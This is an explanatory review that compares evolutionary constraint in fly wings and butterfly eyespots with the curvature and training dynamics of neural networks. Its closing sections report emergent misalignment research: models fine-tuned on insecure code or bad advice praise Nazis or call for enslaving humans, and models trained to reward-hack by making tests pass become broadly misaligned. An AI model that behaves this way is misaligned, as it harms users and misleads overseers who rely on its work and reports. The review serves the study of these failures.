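| Corridor of optima | The optima of different species lie roughly along gmax, because selection shapes both | Evolution away from gmax need not be slower |
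| Fluctuating selection | Populations follow a moving optimum more closely where they have more variation | Differences between species do not build up over time |
| Selection on a correlated trait | Mutations that change the measured traits also change another trait under selection | Unusual forms have lower fitness even where the measured traits don't matter |

### Constraint or a corridor of optima

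Wing area and body mass in birds illustrate the corridor. Heavier birds need larger wings, so the optima for different species lie roughly along a line. Within each population, selection against wings that are too large or too small for the bird's mass could also maintain a genetic correlation between the two traits. Gmax would then predict the direction of divergence without causing it.

In the 2024 review, Schluter proposes using rates of evolution to tell constraint from a corridor. He cites evidence from vertebrates and fruit flies that evolution is slower in directions with little genetic variance. Rohner and Berger applied a similar test to each branch of the fly family tree and did not find this pattern. If anything, wing shape evolved slightly more slowly in its most variable directions than in others.

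Rohner and Berger think a form of the corridor explanation is more plausible, in which selection favours particular relationships between wing size and shape. Their data support this only partly, because the correlation between divergence and mutational variance fell only from 0.89 to 0.82 when they removed the shape differences associated with wing size.

Holstad and colleagues reject the corridor as a general explanation. They calculate that the strength of stabilising selection would have to vary at least ten-thousandfold to produce the observed differences in evolvability. They also argue that, because selection needs time to shape genetic variation, the corridor should produce a match at least as strong among species as among populations, but the observed match is weaker among species.

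A direct test would require locating the optima independently, for example by working out how well different wings would fly. Schluter points out that researchers often estimate optima from the averages of existing species. Those estimates can't reveal optima that no species has reached.

### Following an optimum that keeps moving

Holstad and colleagues propose that optima fluctuate quickly within a limited range. In their model, the variance of a population's average over time is

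D = V × r/(r + a)

Here V is the variance of the optimum, a is the rate at which the optimum returns to its central value, and r is the rate at which the population closes the gap to the optimum, which equals evolvability times the strength of stabilising selection. The population shows 9% of the optimum's variance if r is a tenth of a, 50% if the two rates are equal, and 91% if r is ten times a. Evolvability therefore matters a great deal when populations adapt slowly compared with the fluctuations, and very little when they adapt quickly.

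The fossil data fit the model well but cannot show whether r or a is larger, so Holstad and colleagues argue from typical values. Suppose a displaced optimum moves halfway back in 30 years and the organism has one generation a year. For a trait with the median evolvability, r stays below a if a 10% departure from the optimum reduces fitness by no more than about 2%.

This model explains why fossil traits change so much over short intervals and so little over long ones. Holstad and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explain fly wings. If all fly wings fluctuated around one central shape, closely related families would be no more alike than distant ones. But Rohner and Berger found that the evolutionary tree accounts for 86% of the variance in wing shape among families.

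### Simulated selection on wing size alone

The remaining explanation involves apparent selection, in which a trait seems to be under selection because the genes that affect it also affect something else. Two papers from 2026 apply this idea to fly wings.

Cai (2026), in *Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings*, simulates populations of 500 sexually reproducing individuals whose fitness depends only on wing size. Each mutation affects size and all 24 measures of wing shape, with effects that follow the M matrix estimated by Houle and colleagues. Twenty copies of the same population then evolve separately for 20,000 generations, and the optimal wing size changes at a different steady rate in each.

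Wing shape has no effect on fitness in this model, but it still evolves more slowly than it would by drift alone. A mutation that changes shape usually changes size as well, so selection on size tends to remove it. Under strong selection on size, shape diverged about a hundred times more slowly than when size and shape both drifted. The aspects of shape with the most mutational variance also had the most genetic variance and diverged the most, as in real flies.

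This match is weak evidence for selection on size in particular, because it also appeared when Cai selected on one aspect of wing shape instead, and theory predicts it under pure drift. The slowdown is more informative, but a hundredfold reduction is much smaller than the ten-thousandfold gap in real flies. Cai notes that stronger selection or slower-moving optima would make the reduction larger, and that researchers still need to measure whether selection on wing size in nature is strong enough.

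Better evidence comes from the ratio of genetic variance to mutational variance. Drift alone would make this ratio roughly equal for every trait, whereas selection lowers it most in the trait it acts on, as the simulations showed. In *D. melanogaster*, wing size has a ratio of 72, the lowest of all 25 traits, while the measures of shape have a median of 347.

Cai also compared selection on size with selection that favours the same trait combinations as mutation does, which is one version of the corridor explanation. The comparison uses the effective number of independent directions in a matrix:

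(sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

where the variances are those along the matrix's own axes. Two axes with variances of 1 and 1 give 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give about 1.2. For five wing traits in another fruit fly, the M matrix has 1.80 effective directions. Simulated selection on size produced G matrices with about 2.1 or 2.2, because it removed variance along the longest axis. The corridor version left the number close to that of M. The fly's real G matrix has even more effective directions than the simulations of selection on size. This favours selection on size over that version of the corridor but suggests that other factors also matter.

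### Measured selection on wing shape

Brändén and De Lisle (2026), in *Apparent stabilizing selection explains micro- and macroevolution of Drosophila wings*, measured selection on wing shape in a population of *D. melanogaster* that had lived in the laboratory for more than 500 generations. Each test fly spent two days in a vial with a mate and a rival of its own sex, both carrying two copies of a mutation for brown eyes. The test fly's offspring had red eyes, so counting eye colours showed how well it had competed. The researchers scored 91,632 offspring from 2,110 parents and obtained complete records of wing shape and fitness for 1,806 test flies.

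Flies with unusual wings left fewer offspring. Selection was stabilising in nearly every direction of wing shape, and stronger in directions with more variation. Selection against total distance from the average shape would produce this pattern, because the most variable directions contribute most to that distance.

Brändén and De Lisle suggest that gene variants with large effects on wing shape also tend to harm other traits. They think selection is probably acting on those traits rather than on the wings themselves, since flight matters little in a vial. As further evidence, they found no loss of fitness in 29 flies that lacked some of the cross-veins in their wings, a much more drastic change. With so few flies, however, the 95% interval includes a reduction of more than 60% in the odds that a given offspring was theirs.

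Selection was about ten times as strong in males as in females. This difference could reflect direct selection on wings, since males use them to sing and display to females. Brändén and De Lisle respond that the colour patterns males display are largely unrelated to wing shape, but wing shape could still affect song.

The difference between the sexes may also explain why Rohner and Berger found no such selection. They raised 71 family lines of *S. punctum* in small vials and compared wing shape with lifespan, speed of development, juvenile survival, body size and early reproduction. Neither wing shape nor distance from the average shape was related to any of these. Brändén and De Lisle point out that this analysis covered only female fitness, not how well males competed for mates. In their own experiment, data from females alone would have shown little sign of selection.

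The two studies also differed in species and in their chances of detecting an effect. With 71 lines, a correlation must exceed about 0.23 to be statistically significant, and Rohner and Berger warn that they could have missed weaker ones. Measuring the competitive success of male *S. punctum* would test the proposed explanation.

Both 2026 papers attribute the slow evolution of wing shape to pleiotropy, but they differ on which trait is responsible. Cai thinks it is mainly wing size. When Brändén and De Lisle adjusted for wing size, their estimate of selection against unusual shapes fell by only about 13%, so size explains little of the selection in their vials. Size may matter more in the wild, where flies depend on flight.

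### From one population to a whole family

Brändén and De Lisle then calculated whether the selection they measured could keep species as similar as they are. In their model, each species drifts randomly while selection pulls it back towards a single optimum. In the long run,

variance among species = G / (2αN)

where G is the total genetic variance in wing shape, α is the strength of the pull and N is the effective population size, which determines how fast a population drifts. The model matches the real differences among species if N is about 140, with an upper limit near 5,000. Without stabilising selection, N would have to be nearly 20 million.

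Some estimates of N for fruit flies are around 200, but others exceed a million. At a million, the model's predicted variance among species is about 7,000 times too small, so the problem becomes explaining why species differ as much as they do. The calculation is also rough because it sets α equal to the curvature of fitness, although in the Lande equation the pull also depends on genetic variance.

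A single shared optimum also conflicts with the resemblance between related species, because in the model a species loses half of any inherited difference in about 4,000 generations, or roughly 400 years. Brändén and De Lisle suggest that several optima, or optima that move, would resolve this conflict. They acknowledge that their results do not explain why wing shape varies more in some directions than in others, and they think development is the more likely cause. Selection could therefore set the slow pace of wing evolution while developmental bias influences its direction.

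### Selecting against a genetic correlation

In an artificial selection experiment, the researcher decides which animals breed, so selection doesn't have to be inferred as it does in comparative studies. *Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters* (Allen, Beldade and colleagues, 2008) reports such an experiment on the butterfly *Bicyclus anynana*, whose wings carry rows of eyespots with a black inner ring and a gold outer ring. Eyespots on the same butterfly tend to be similar in size and in their balance of black and gold.

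In some lines, Allen and colleagues selected two eyespots to change in the same direction, for example by both becoming larger. In others they selected against the correlation, for one larger and one smaller eyespot, or one blacker and one more golden. Each direction had two replicate lines. These are the average responses over ten generations, per unit of selection applied:

| | With the correlation | Against the correlation |
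|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Size | 0.33 | 0.31 |

Selection against the correlation in size soon produced combinations of large and small eyespots that the starting population did not have. The same kind of selection on colour produced no new combinations, and some lines showed no significant response.

The genetic correlations, 0.68 for colour and 0.58 for size, did not predict this contrast. For two traits with equal genetic variances and a correlation of r, the Lande equation gives a response against the correlation that is (1 − r)/(1 + r) times the response with it, if the selection gradient is equally strong in both directions. This ratio is 19% for colour and 27% for size. These percentages are not directly comparable with the table, because the experiment measured selection by how far the chosen parents differed from the average, not by the gradient, but they imply that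 colour and size should have behaved similarly.

Allen and colleagues think the difference lies in development. The centre of each eyespot produces its own chemical signal, and the signal's strength determines the eyespot's size. The eyespot's colours depend on how the surrounding tissue responds to the signal, and this response seems to be the same across large areas of the wing. When the researchers damaged wings to induce extra eyespots, these had the colour balance of the selected line, even where eyespots don't normally form.

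Sampling error could also explain some of the contrast. The genetic correlation for colour had a standard error of 0.15, and if the true value were 0.9, the Lande equation would give 5% instead of 19%. Either way, an estimated G matrix was a poor guide to which correlation selection could break.

Walter, in *Experimental evidence that phenotypic evolution but not plasticity occurs along genetic lines*, reanalyses an experiment in which populations of *D. melanogaster* lived at either 16°C or 25°C for 116 weeks, about 29 generations in the cold and 58 in the heat. The hot and cold populations evolved different wing shapes. The direction of this divergence was close to gmax when estimated from flies raised at 16°C, but not from flies raised at 25°C, so whether evolution appears to follow gmax depends on the environment in which one measures G. The experimenters controlled the temperature but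 not the direction of selection on the wings, so selection may have favoured change along gmax.

### Why a match does not identify the cause

Suppose that mutation adds ten times as much variance to one trait as to another. If species diverge by drift, the variance among them will eventually be ten times as large in the first trait. The data would look the same if every species had instead reached its optimum and the optima happened to vary ten times as much in the first trait. Doubling the supply of mutations that affect the second trait would increase its divergence under drift, but not if the species were already at their optima.

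A match between the available variation and the outcome is therefore not enough to show that the variation caused the outcome. Testing this requires changing the variation while keeping selection the same, or at least applying the same selection to traits that vary in different ways. The butterfly experiment did the latter and provides good evidence that development can limit the response to selection over ten generations, but nobody can run such an experiment over 40 million years.

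A similar problem arises in neural networks when gradients line up with the Hessian's directions of highest curvature, since both come from the same loss. But a training run is much easier to repeat than the history of the flies, and an engineer can change the preconditioner without changing the loss or the starting parameters.

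## Measurements of loss curvature during network training

Researchers test which directions matter for learning by measuring the curvature of a network's loss partway through training, then continuing with updates that either exclude the directions of highest curvature or follow only those directions. The results contradicted what earlier measurements had suggested about which directions matter.

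### How to measure a Hessian

The eigenvalues of a Hessian are the curvatures along its own axes, and the full list of them is its spectrum. A model with 150 million parameters has a Hessian with more than 10¹⁶ entries, too many to store. But two gradients are enough to estimate the product of the Hessian and any direction v:

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / 2ε

where ε is a small number. The Lanczos method starts from a random direction, multiplies it by the Hessian repeatedly, and keeps each new direction at right angles to the earlier ones. After m multiplications it gives m representative eigenvalues, each with a weight that indicates how many real eigenvalues it stands for.

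Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, estimate that m multiplications with this method can resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest. They used 1,200 multiplications on a language model with 150 million parameters, enough, by this estimate, to resolve eigenvalues a million times smaller than the largest. Storing the directions took about 750 gigabytes for each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training).

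Studies of larger models have used far fewer multiplications. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) used 10 on OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, and *HessFormer* (2025) could not go beyond 10 on a DeepSeek model with 70 billion. By the same rule, 10 multiplications cover a range of only about a hundred to one, so these spectra show the largest eigenvalues but little detail near zero.

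The measured spectrum also depends on ε. For Pythia-160M, a small language model, Granziol and Juarev found a few clearly separate large eigenvalues when ε was between 0.0001 and 0.001. When ε was 0.00001 or 0.01, the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

### A few large eigenvalues and a long tail

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, write that the Hessian of a classifier's loss typically has one large eigenvalue per class and many others near zero. A network that sorts photographs into ten classes therefore has about ten directions of high curvature in its parameter space.

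A language model is also a classifier, with one class for each token (word or word fragment) that could come next. Meterez and colleagues studied a model with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. When it trained on batches of 1 or 64 text sequences, its spectrum had a break near the 8,192nd eigenvalue. The directions before the break were mostly in the final layer, which scores the possible next tokens, and those after it were spread across the whole network. With batches of 1,024 the break disappeared, which Meterez and colleagues attribute to Adam's preconditioner.

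The eigenvalues fall slowly beyond the break. In the Gauss-Newton matrix, the part of the Hessian that remains if one treats the network as linear in its parameters, the i-th eigenvalue was roughly proportional to 1/i. The nine million eigenvalues ranked from one million to ten million would then add up to about as much as the 900,000 ranked from 100,000 to one million. The many eigenvalues near zero therefore account for a lot of curvature in total, even though each direction has very little.

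Some eigenvalues of the Hessian are negative, meaning that the loss curves downward in those directions, and measurements of their size conflict. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, found that after the first phase of training the most negative curvature was at most a tenth as large as the most positive. Meterez and colleagues found negative eigenvalues as large as the positive ones at a batch size of 64, and much larger at 1,024. Both groups rescaled the Hessian by the preconditioner. Meterez and colleagues suspect that their large negative eigenvalues come from neurons that almost never activate, for which Adam divides by a number close to zero.

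The curvature also links different layers. Granziol and Juarev multiplied a Hessian by random directions with and without the entries that connect one layer to another. For Qwen-0.6B, leaving those entries out gave an error 94% as large as the true result. Many methods for compressing or analysing language models leave them out. This resembles predicting evolution from the variances in a G matrix while ignoring the covariances.

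### Where learning happens

Gur-Ari and colleagues split the gradient of a classifier with k classes into two parts, one in the k directions where the loss curves most and one in all the others. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, and a convolutional network and the larger ResNet-18 on small photographs, with ten classes in each case. In all three networks, the top ten directions' share of the gradient's squared length started small and soon came close to 1. The subspace spanned by these directions also changed fairly little after about the first hundred steps.

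A small gradient step lowers the loss by about the step size times the squared length of the gradient. Gur-Ari and colleagues reasoned that a step using only the part of the gradient along high-curvature directions should work almost as well, and suggested that learning may happen in a tiny, slowly changing subspace.

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested this by training with each part alone. They used a fully connected network on 5,000 images of digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 photographs and a transformer on 1,000 sentences that it had to label as positive or negative. Each network first trained normally with SGD until, on a moving average, more than 95% of the gradient's length lay in the steepest directions (ten for each of the first two networks and two for the transformer). Training then continued with the whole update, with only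 the steep part, or with the steep part removed. They recalculated the steepest directions at every step.

When training used only the steep part of each update, the loss stopped falling and eventually rose slowly. Removing the steep part took away most of each update's length, yet the loss fell about as well as in normal training. The switch to these modified updates came when training accuracy was about 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer, so both still had plenty of room to improve.

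Song and colleagues explain this by picturing the loss as a valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. Their simplest version is

L = ½(1000x² + y²)

At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the gradient is (10, 0.5), so almost all of it points across the valley. But moving to the valley floor would lower the loss by only 0.05, while moving along the floor to the minimum would lower it by 0.125. Minibatch noise also keeps pushing x away from zero, so most of each update undoes recent noise.

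One experiment tested the role of noise by switching from minibatches to the full dataset in the middle of training. The steep directions' share of the gradient dropped almost to 0. In a separate run that switched from the full dataset to minibatches, their share jumped to nearly 1.

A population that drifts around a narrow fitness ridge could mislead a biologist in the same way. In any one generation, most of the selection gradient would point back toward the ridge, but slow movement along it would produce the lasting change.

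Later experiments suggest that the steep directions matter mainly for stability. *BSFA* (2025) scaled the steep part of the update and the remainder separately, and found that the steep part had little effect on training speed while the remainder had a large effect. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) removed the steep part from the start of training. Accuracy was often as good as with normal training, but many runs with larger step sizes diverged. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) repeated the main result with several machines training copies of a network and regularly averaging them.

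Adam may owe some of its speed to the same effect. In full-batch tests on the transformer, Song and colleagues calculated how far each optimiser moved relative to the steep part of the gradient and relative to the rest. This effective step size was 0.01 for both parts with plain gradient descent. For Adam with momentum, it averaged 0.0004 for the steep part and 2.66 for the rest.

Learning can still happen in a small subspace if it is chosen differently. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) chose directions by how strongly the final parameters depend on the starting ones. Training worked in about 300 of the directions where this dependence was weakest. *A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) kept the Hessian's eigenvectors but ranked them by their share of the gradient instead of their curvature.

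### The edge of stability

Curvature also depends on the optimiser. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks using all the data in every step and tracked the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. The sharpness tended to rise until it reached the overshooting limit of 2 divided by the step size, then stayed at or just above it, in a regime called the edge of stability.

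With a step size of 0.01, for example, the sharpness of a small image classifier rose to 200. The parameters then began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later. But training did not diverge, and the loss kept falling over longer periods, with many small rises.

When Cohen and colleagues cut the step size during training, which raised the limit from 200 to 300, the sharpness immediately started to climb again and stopped at the new limit. They also trained VGG, a larger image network, with extremely small steps, and its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay below the limit, this network would have needed a step size below about 0.0009.

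One explanation for why training does not diverge is self-stabilisation. If the loss contains a term ½sx², where s is another parameter that controls the curvature along x, the slope of this term with respect to s is ½x². When x swings widely, each gradient step therefore also lowers s, which reduces the curvature and damps the swings.

Language models often train at the edge of stability too. Cai and colleagues examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 runs, with models of up to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation, corrected it for negative curvature, and simulated training at various step sizes. In one example, the simulation was stable at the real step size but diverged at a step size 20% larger. Training left the edge after a large enough cut in the step size, and runs with small batches were not at it.

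Meterez and colleagues take a different view of small batches. They varied both the batch size and the step size, and concluded that small-batch training is at an edge set by gradient noise, where an even smaller batch would make the approximation diverge. They excluded the 1% of text sequences with the most extreme curvature from their test, because otherwise a single spike made nearly every simulation diverge.

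A G matrix also changes under the process it directs. Selection uses up genetic variance fastest where fitness curves most, which keeps a population below the overshooting limit. In gradient descent, by contrast, the step size stays fixed, and the parameters move into regions of higher curvature until they reach the limit. Two runs that reach it with step sizes of 0.01 and 0.02 will have sharpness of about 200 and 100, respectively. This difference comes from the step size the engineer chose and need not reflect any difference in the task.

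### Flat and steep depend on the coordinates

The loss around the same function can be flat or steep, depending on the parameters used to express it. In an earlier example, a weight was written as the product uv, whose metric is u² + v². If this weight is the network's output, the desired output is 1 and the loss is half the squared error, then the sharpness at a perfect fit equals the metric, which is 2 for (u, v) = (1, 1) and about 100 for (10, 0.1). Biologists have a similar problem with gmax, which depends on the units of the traits.

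One solution is to measure distance by the change in outputs instead of the change in parameters. The curvature is then 1 for both pairs. Dong and Cheng use this kind of distance to define curvature for networks with one hidden layer. If each hidden unit squares its input, a single symmetric matrix determines the function, so they can work with that matrix instead of the individual weights. The local learning coefficient, λ, also avoids the problem because it stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of parameters.

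The tangent kernel in the example is also u² + v², and *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the kernel depends on the parametrization as well as on the training examples.

The right measure depends on the question. Ordinary curvature sets the upper limit on stable step sizes, which is 1 for the first pair and about 0.02 for the second. But generalisation depends on the function a network computes, so a claim that flat solutions generalise better needs a measure that gives the same value to networks that compute the same function.

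### How the tangent kernel changes

If the tangent kernel stayed constant, its eigenvalues at the start would determine how fast a network learned everything else. Meterez and colleagues tested how long this assumption holds in their language model. At various checkpoints they replaced the model with a linear approximation, which has a fixed kernel, and trained that instead. The table shows how long the approximation predicted the fall in the loss to within 10%, as a percentage of the full run. Each test covered 10% of the run, so the highest possible value is 10%.

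| Training completed | Batch size 1 | Batch size 64 | Batch size 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| 80% | 9.0% | 7.1% | 7.4% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The kernel is therefore a poor approximation early in training but a good one near the end. Part of the improvement may come from the shrinking step size in these runs, since any local approximation stays accurate for longer when the parameters move less.

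In a vision transformer, the kernel also changed mostly early in training. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked it for ten training examples over 800 epochs (passes through the data) and found that it settled within the first 50 to 200. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) links the kernel's change to the edge of stability, finding that the kernel came to match the target function fastest while the sharpness was falling.

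The kernel is steadier during fine-tuning, the further training of a trained model on a narrower task. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a language model's kernel changes during fine-tuning but keeps nearly the same direction, much as the G matrices of *Anolis* lizards changed in size but kept their main axis. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the kernel nearly constant by penalising movement away from the starting weights, then uses the kernel's spectrum to predict how well fine-tuning will work.

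### Predicting what a model learns first

No published study appears to have used a measured Hessian or tangent kernel to predict the order in which a language model would learn several behaviours, and then checked the prediction. Spectral bias predicts that a network learns the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying parts, but these parts are hard to match to behaviours such as honesty or flattery.

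The closest work, *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026), explains why language models give less varied answers after reinforcement learning, but does not predict when the change happens. Tomihari splits the kernel into a part that depends on how similar the model's internal representations of two texts are, and a part that depends on how training changes those representations. The representations were quite similar even for unrelated texts, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B (1 would mean the same direction).

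If these similarities are never negative, the first part of the kernel causes a reward for a token in one context to raise that token's score more than any other token's, even in unrelated contexts. Models mostly produce tokens that already have high scores, so reward tends to make the models more confident.

The linear approximation failed almost immediately in early pretraining, so a forecast of learning order made at that stage would soon be out of date. Fine-tuning is a more promising setting for such forecasts. A researcher could measure the kernel between several behaviours before fine-tuning, predict which will change first, and compare the prediction with later checkpoints.

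## Fine-tuning experiments that change one behaviour and move others

Shared parameters are the proposed counterpart of pleiotropy. Almost every output of a neural network depends on most of the parameters, so fine-tuning a model to change one behaviour can change others. In the best-known case, training on insecure code made language models give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

### Gradient interference

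Suppose that two tasks have losses L_A and L_B. A small step of gradient descent on task A changes the loss on task B by approximately

ΔL_B ≈ −η ∇L_A · ∇L_B

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results. A positive inner product means that training on task A also improves task B, and a negative one means that it makes task B worse, which is called gradient interference.

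In the two-weight network, task A is the usual example, with inputs 1 and 2 and a desired output of 5. Task B has inputs 1 and 0 and a desired output of −1. With both weights at zero, the gradients of the two losses are (−5, −10) and (1, 0), so their inner product is −5. A step of size 0.1 on task A raises the loss on task B from 0.5 to 1.125. If task B's desired output were 1 instead, the inner product would be 5 and the same step would cut that loss from 0.5 to 0.125.

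The sign can also change during training. If task B's desired output were 0.5, the first step on task A would fit task B perfectly, and every later step would move task B's output further from 0.5. Knowing that two tasks share a weight is therefore not enough to tell whether training on one helps or hurts the other.

### Forgetting and superposition

Forgetting is the loss of an earlier skill during later training. For example, fine-tuning a language model on harmless data, such as maths problems, can make it comply with harmful requests it used to refuse. The usual explanation is that a few training examples have gradients that conflict with safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) concludes that such conflict is enough to cause the loss of safety but not necessary for it.

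*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how forgetting can happen even if the two gradients start at right angles. For example, let x be a parameter direction that matters for safety, and let the fine-tuning loss be −y − cxy. At x = y = 0, the gradient points only along y. But as y grows in proportion to training time t, a slope appears along x, and x grows as ½ct². If the damage to safety is proportional to x², it grows as t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

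Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this law for early training, assuming that the starting model is very well optimised for the safety behaviour and that curvature links the two directions. An inner product of zero before fine-tuning therefore does not guarantee that fine-tuning will leave a behaviour intact.

Superposition, in which a network stores several features in the same units, may also cause side effects. Two units can represent three features as directions 120° apart, but increasing one feature by 1 then lowers the reading of each of the others by 0.5. This complicates experiments that change one feature to see what it does, so *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares its interventions with equally large random ones.

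### The insecure code experiment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security vulnerabilities. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them. Afterwards, the models sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or said that humans should be enslaved. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was most pronounced in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

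*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests. The educational control shows that the side effect depends on the context of the insecure code as well as on the code itself.

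The rates depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the headline 20% rate came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect and found it in other fields. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects, with 6,000 questions in each. Every bad-advice dataset caused broad misalignment, while good advice did not. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice.

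They also rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers, and it became broadly misaligned in many of the fields tested. Because a reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written example, this result makes it less likely that the models simply copied a hostile tone from the training text.

### Replications and failures

Schreiber and Goldstein replicated the insecure code result in GPT-4o but found it much less often in other models. They fine-tuned 12 open models, each twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, and tested whether alignment differed significantly between the insecure and secure versions. It differed in both runs for only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, in one run for three other models, and in neither run for the remaining seven.

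Both consistently affected models have more than 200 billion parameters, but a model probably doesn't have to be that large to be affected. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time after training on other narrow datasets. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, suggest that the format of the data matters. When they rewrote the same content as code instead of advice, misalignment fell by about half on average.

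In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure coding task by step 8 of 40, before misalignment became detectable. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the task. Misalignment counted as avoided if the difference from the secure-code model was not statistically significant, so a small effect could already have been present.

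Researchers also disagree about whether fine-tuning creates misalignment or merely removes earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein favour the second view because models that started out more aligned tended to worsen more. But Wang and colleagues found just as much misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so erosion of that training can't be the whole explanation in that case.

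Some apparent effects come from superficial differences in the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model and make it resistant to the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once Rao and colleagues matched their lengths, the model could become misaligned again.

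A single misalignment rate also does not show which behaviours have changed. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery, after fine-tuning on each of 13 datasets. They excluded test questions from the same field as the training data. Models with nearly equal overall rates often differed widely in which behaviours had changed. A biologist would likewise describe a correlated response by listing the change in each trait.

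### Why training reaches the general solution

A model could fit the insecure code dataset by learning only to write insecure code. Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared such narrow solutions with general ones, in which the model becomes broadly misaligned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) summarises the work as showing that the general solution is much easier to reach, judged by its efficiency and stability. An efficient solution lowers the loss a lot with a small change in the parameters, and a stable one still works after small disturbances.

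If this is right, emergent misalignment is an example of implicit bias. Gradient descent took the small network to the perfect fit nearest its starting point, and fine-tuning may similarly make a small change that affects many answers rather than a larger one that affects only code.

Zhang and colleagues looked for narrower solutions by varying how the step size rose and fell during training on risky financial advice. They found no run with clearly better general behaviour and an equal or lower training loss. Their search was limited to one model and one dataset, and they did not change the training examples.

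### Persona features

Wang and colleagues propose that the general solution is efficient because language models learn to imitate many kinds of character from their training text, including villains. On this account, strengthening a villainous character makes bad advice more likely, which lowers the fine-tuning loss, but it also brings out the character's other behaviours.

They looked for such characters with a sparse autoencoder, which expresses a model's internal activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. From its 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning, then strengthened or weakened each one. The most influential was a "toxic persona" feature that responds to quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the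 fine-tuned models.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) induced misalignment rates of up to 62% in four open models by strengthening individual features. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a similar set of directions before any fine-tuning, which supports the idea that fine-tuning uses something already in the model.

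A feature that affects many behaviours resembles a pleiotropic gene. There is also evidence of sharing in the weights. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* reports that fine-tuning on different narrow datasets changes the weights in similar directions, and that models with weights partway between those of two misaligned models are misaligned too.

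Li and colleagues found that no single direction explains every case of misalignment after fine-tuning. In one Olmo model, the directions associated with misalignment after training on bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77. The bad medical advice and insecure code directions were nearly at right angles, with a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice increased its misalignment.

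They also argue that fine-tuning does not simply switch the model to an evil character. How misaligned a fine-tuned model's answers are depends on how closely the question resembles the fine-tuning data, which is not the case when a model is instructed to play such a character.

Strengthening a feature shows that it can cause misalignment, but not that it was the easiest way to lower the training loss. To test the full explanation, researchers would also need to measure how much each feature lowers the loss for a given change in the parameters.

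### Side effects of reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the intended task, for example by making a program's tests pass without solving the problem. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to do this in the company's own coding environments also became misaligned on unrelated tests. The models had learned about the hacks from their instructions or from artificial documents added to their training data.

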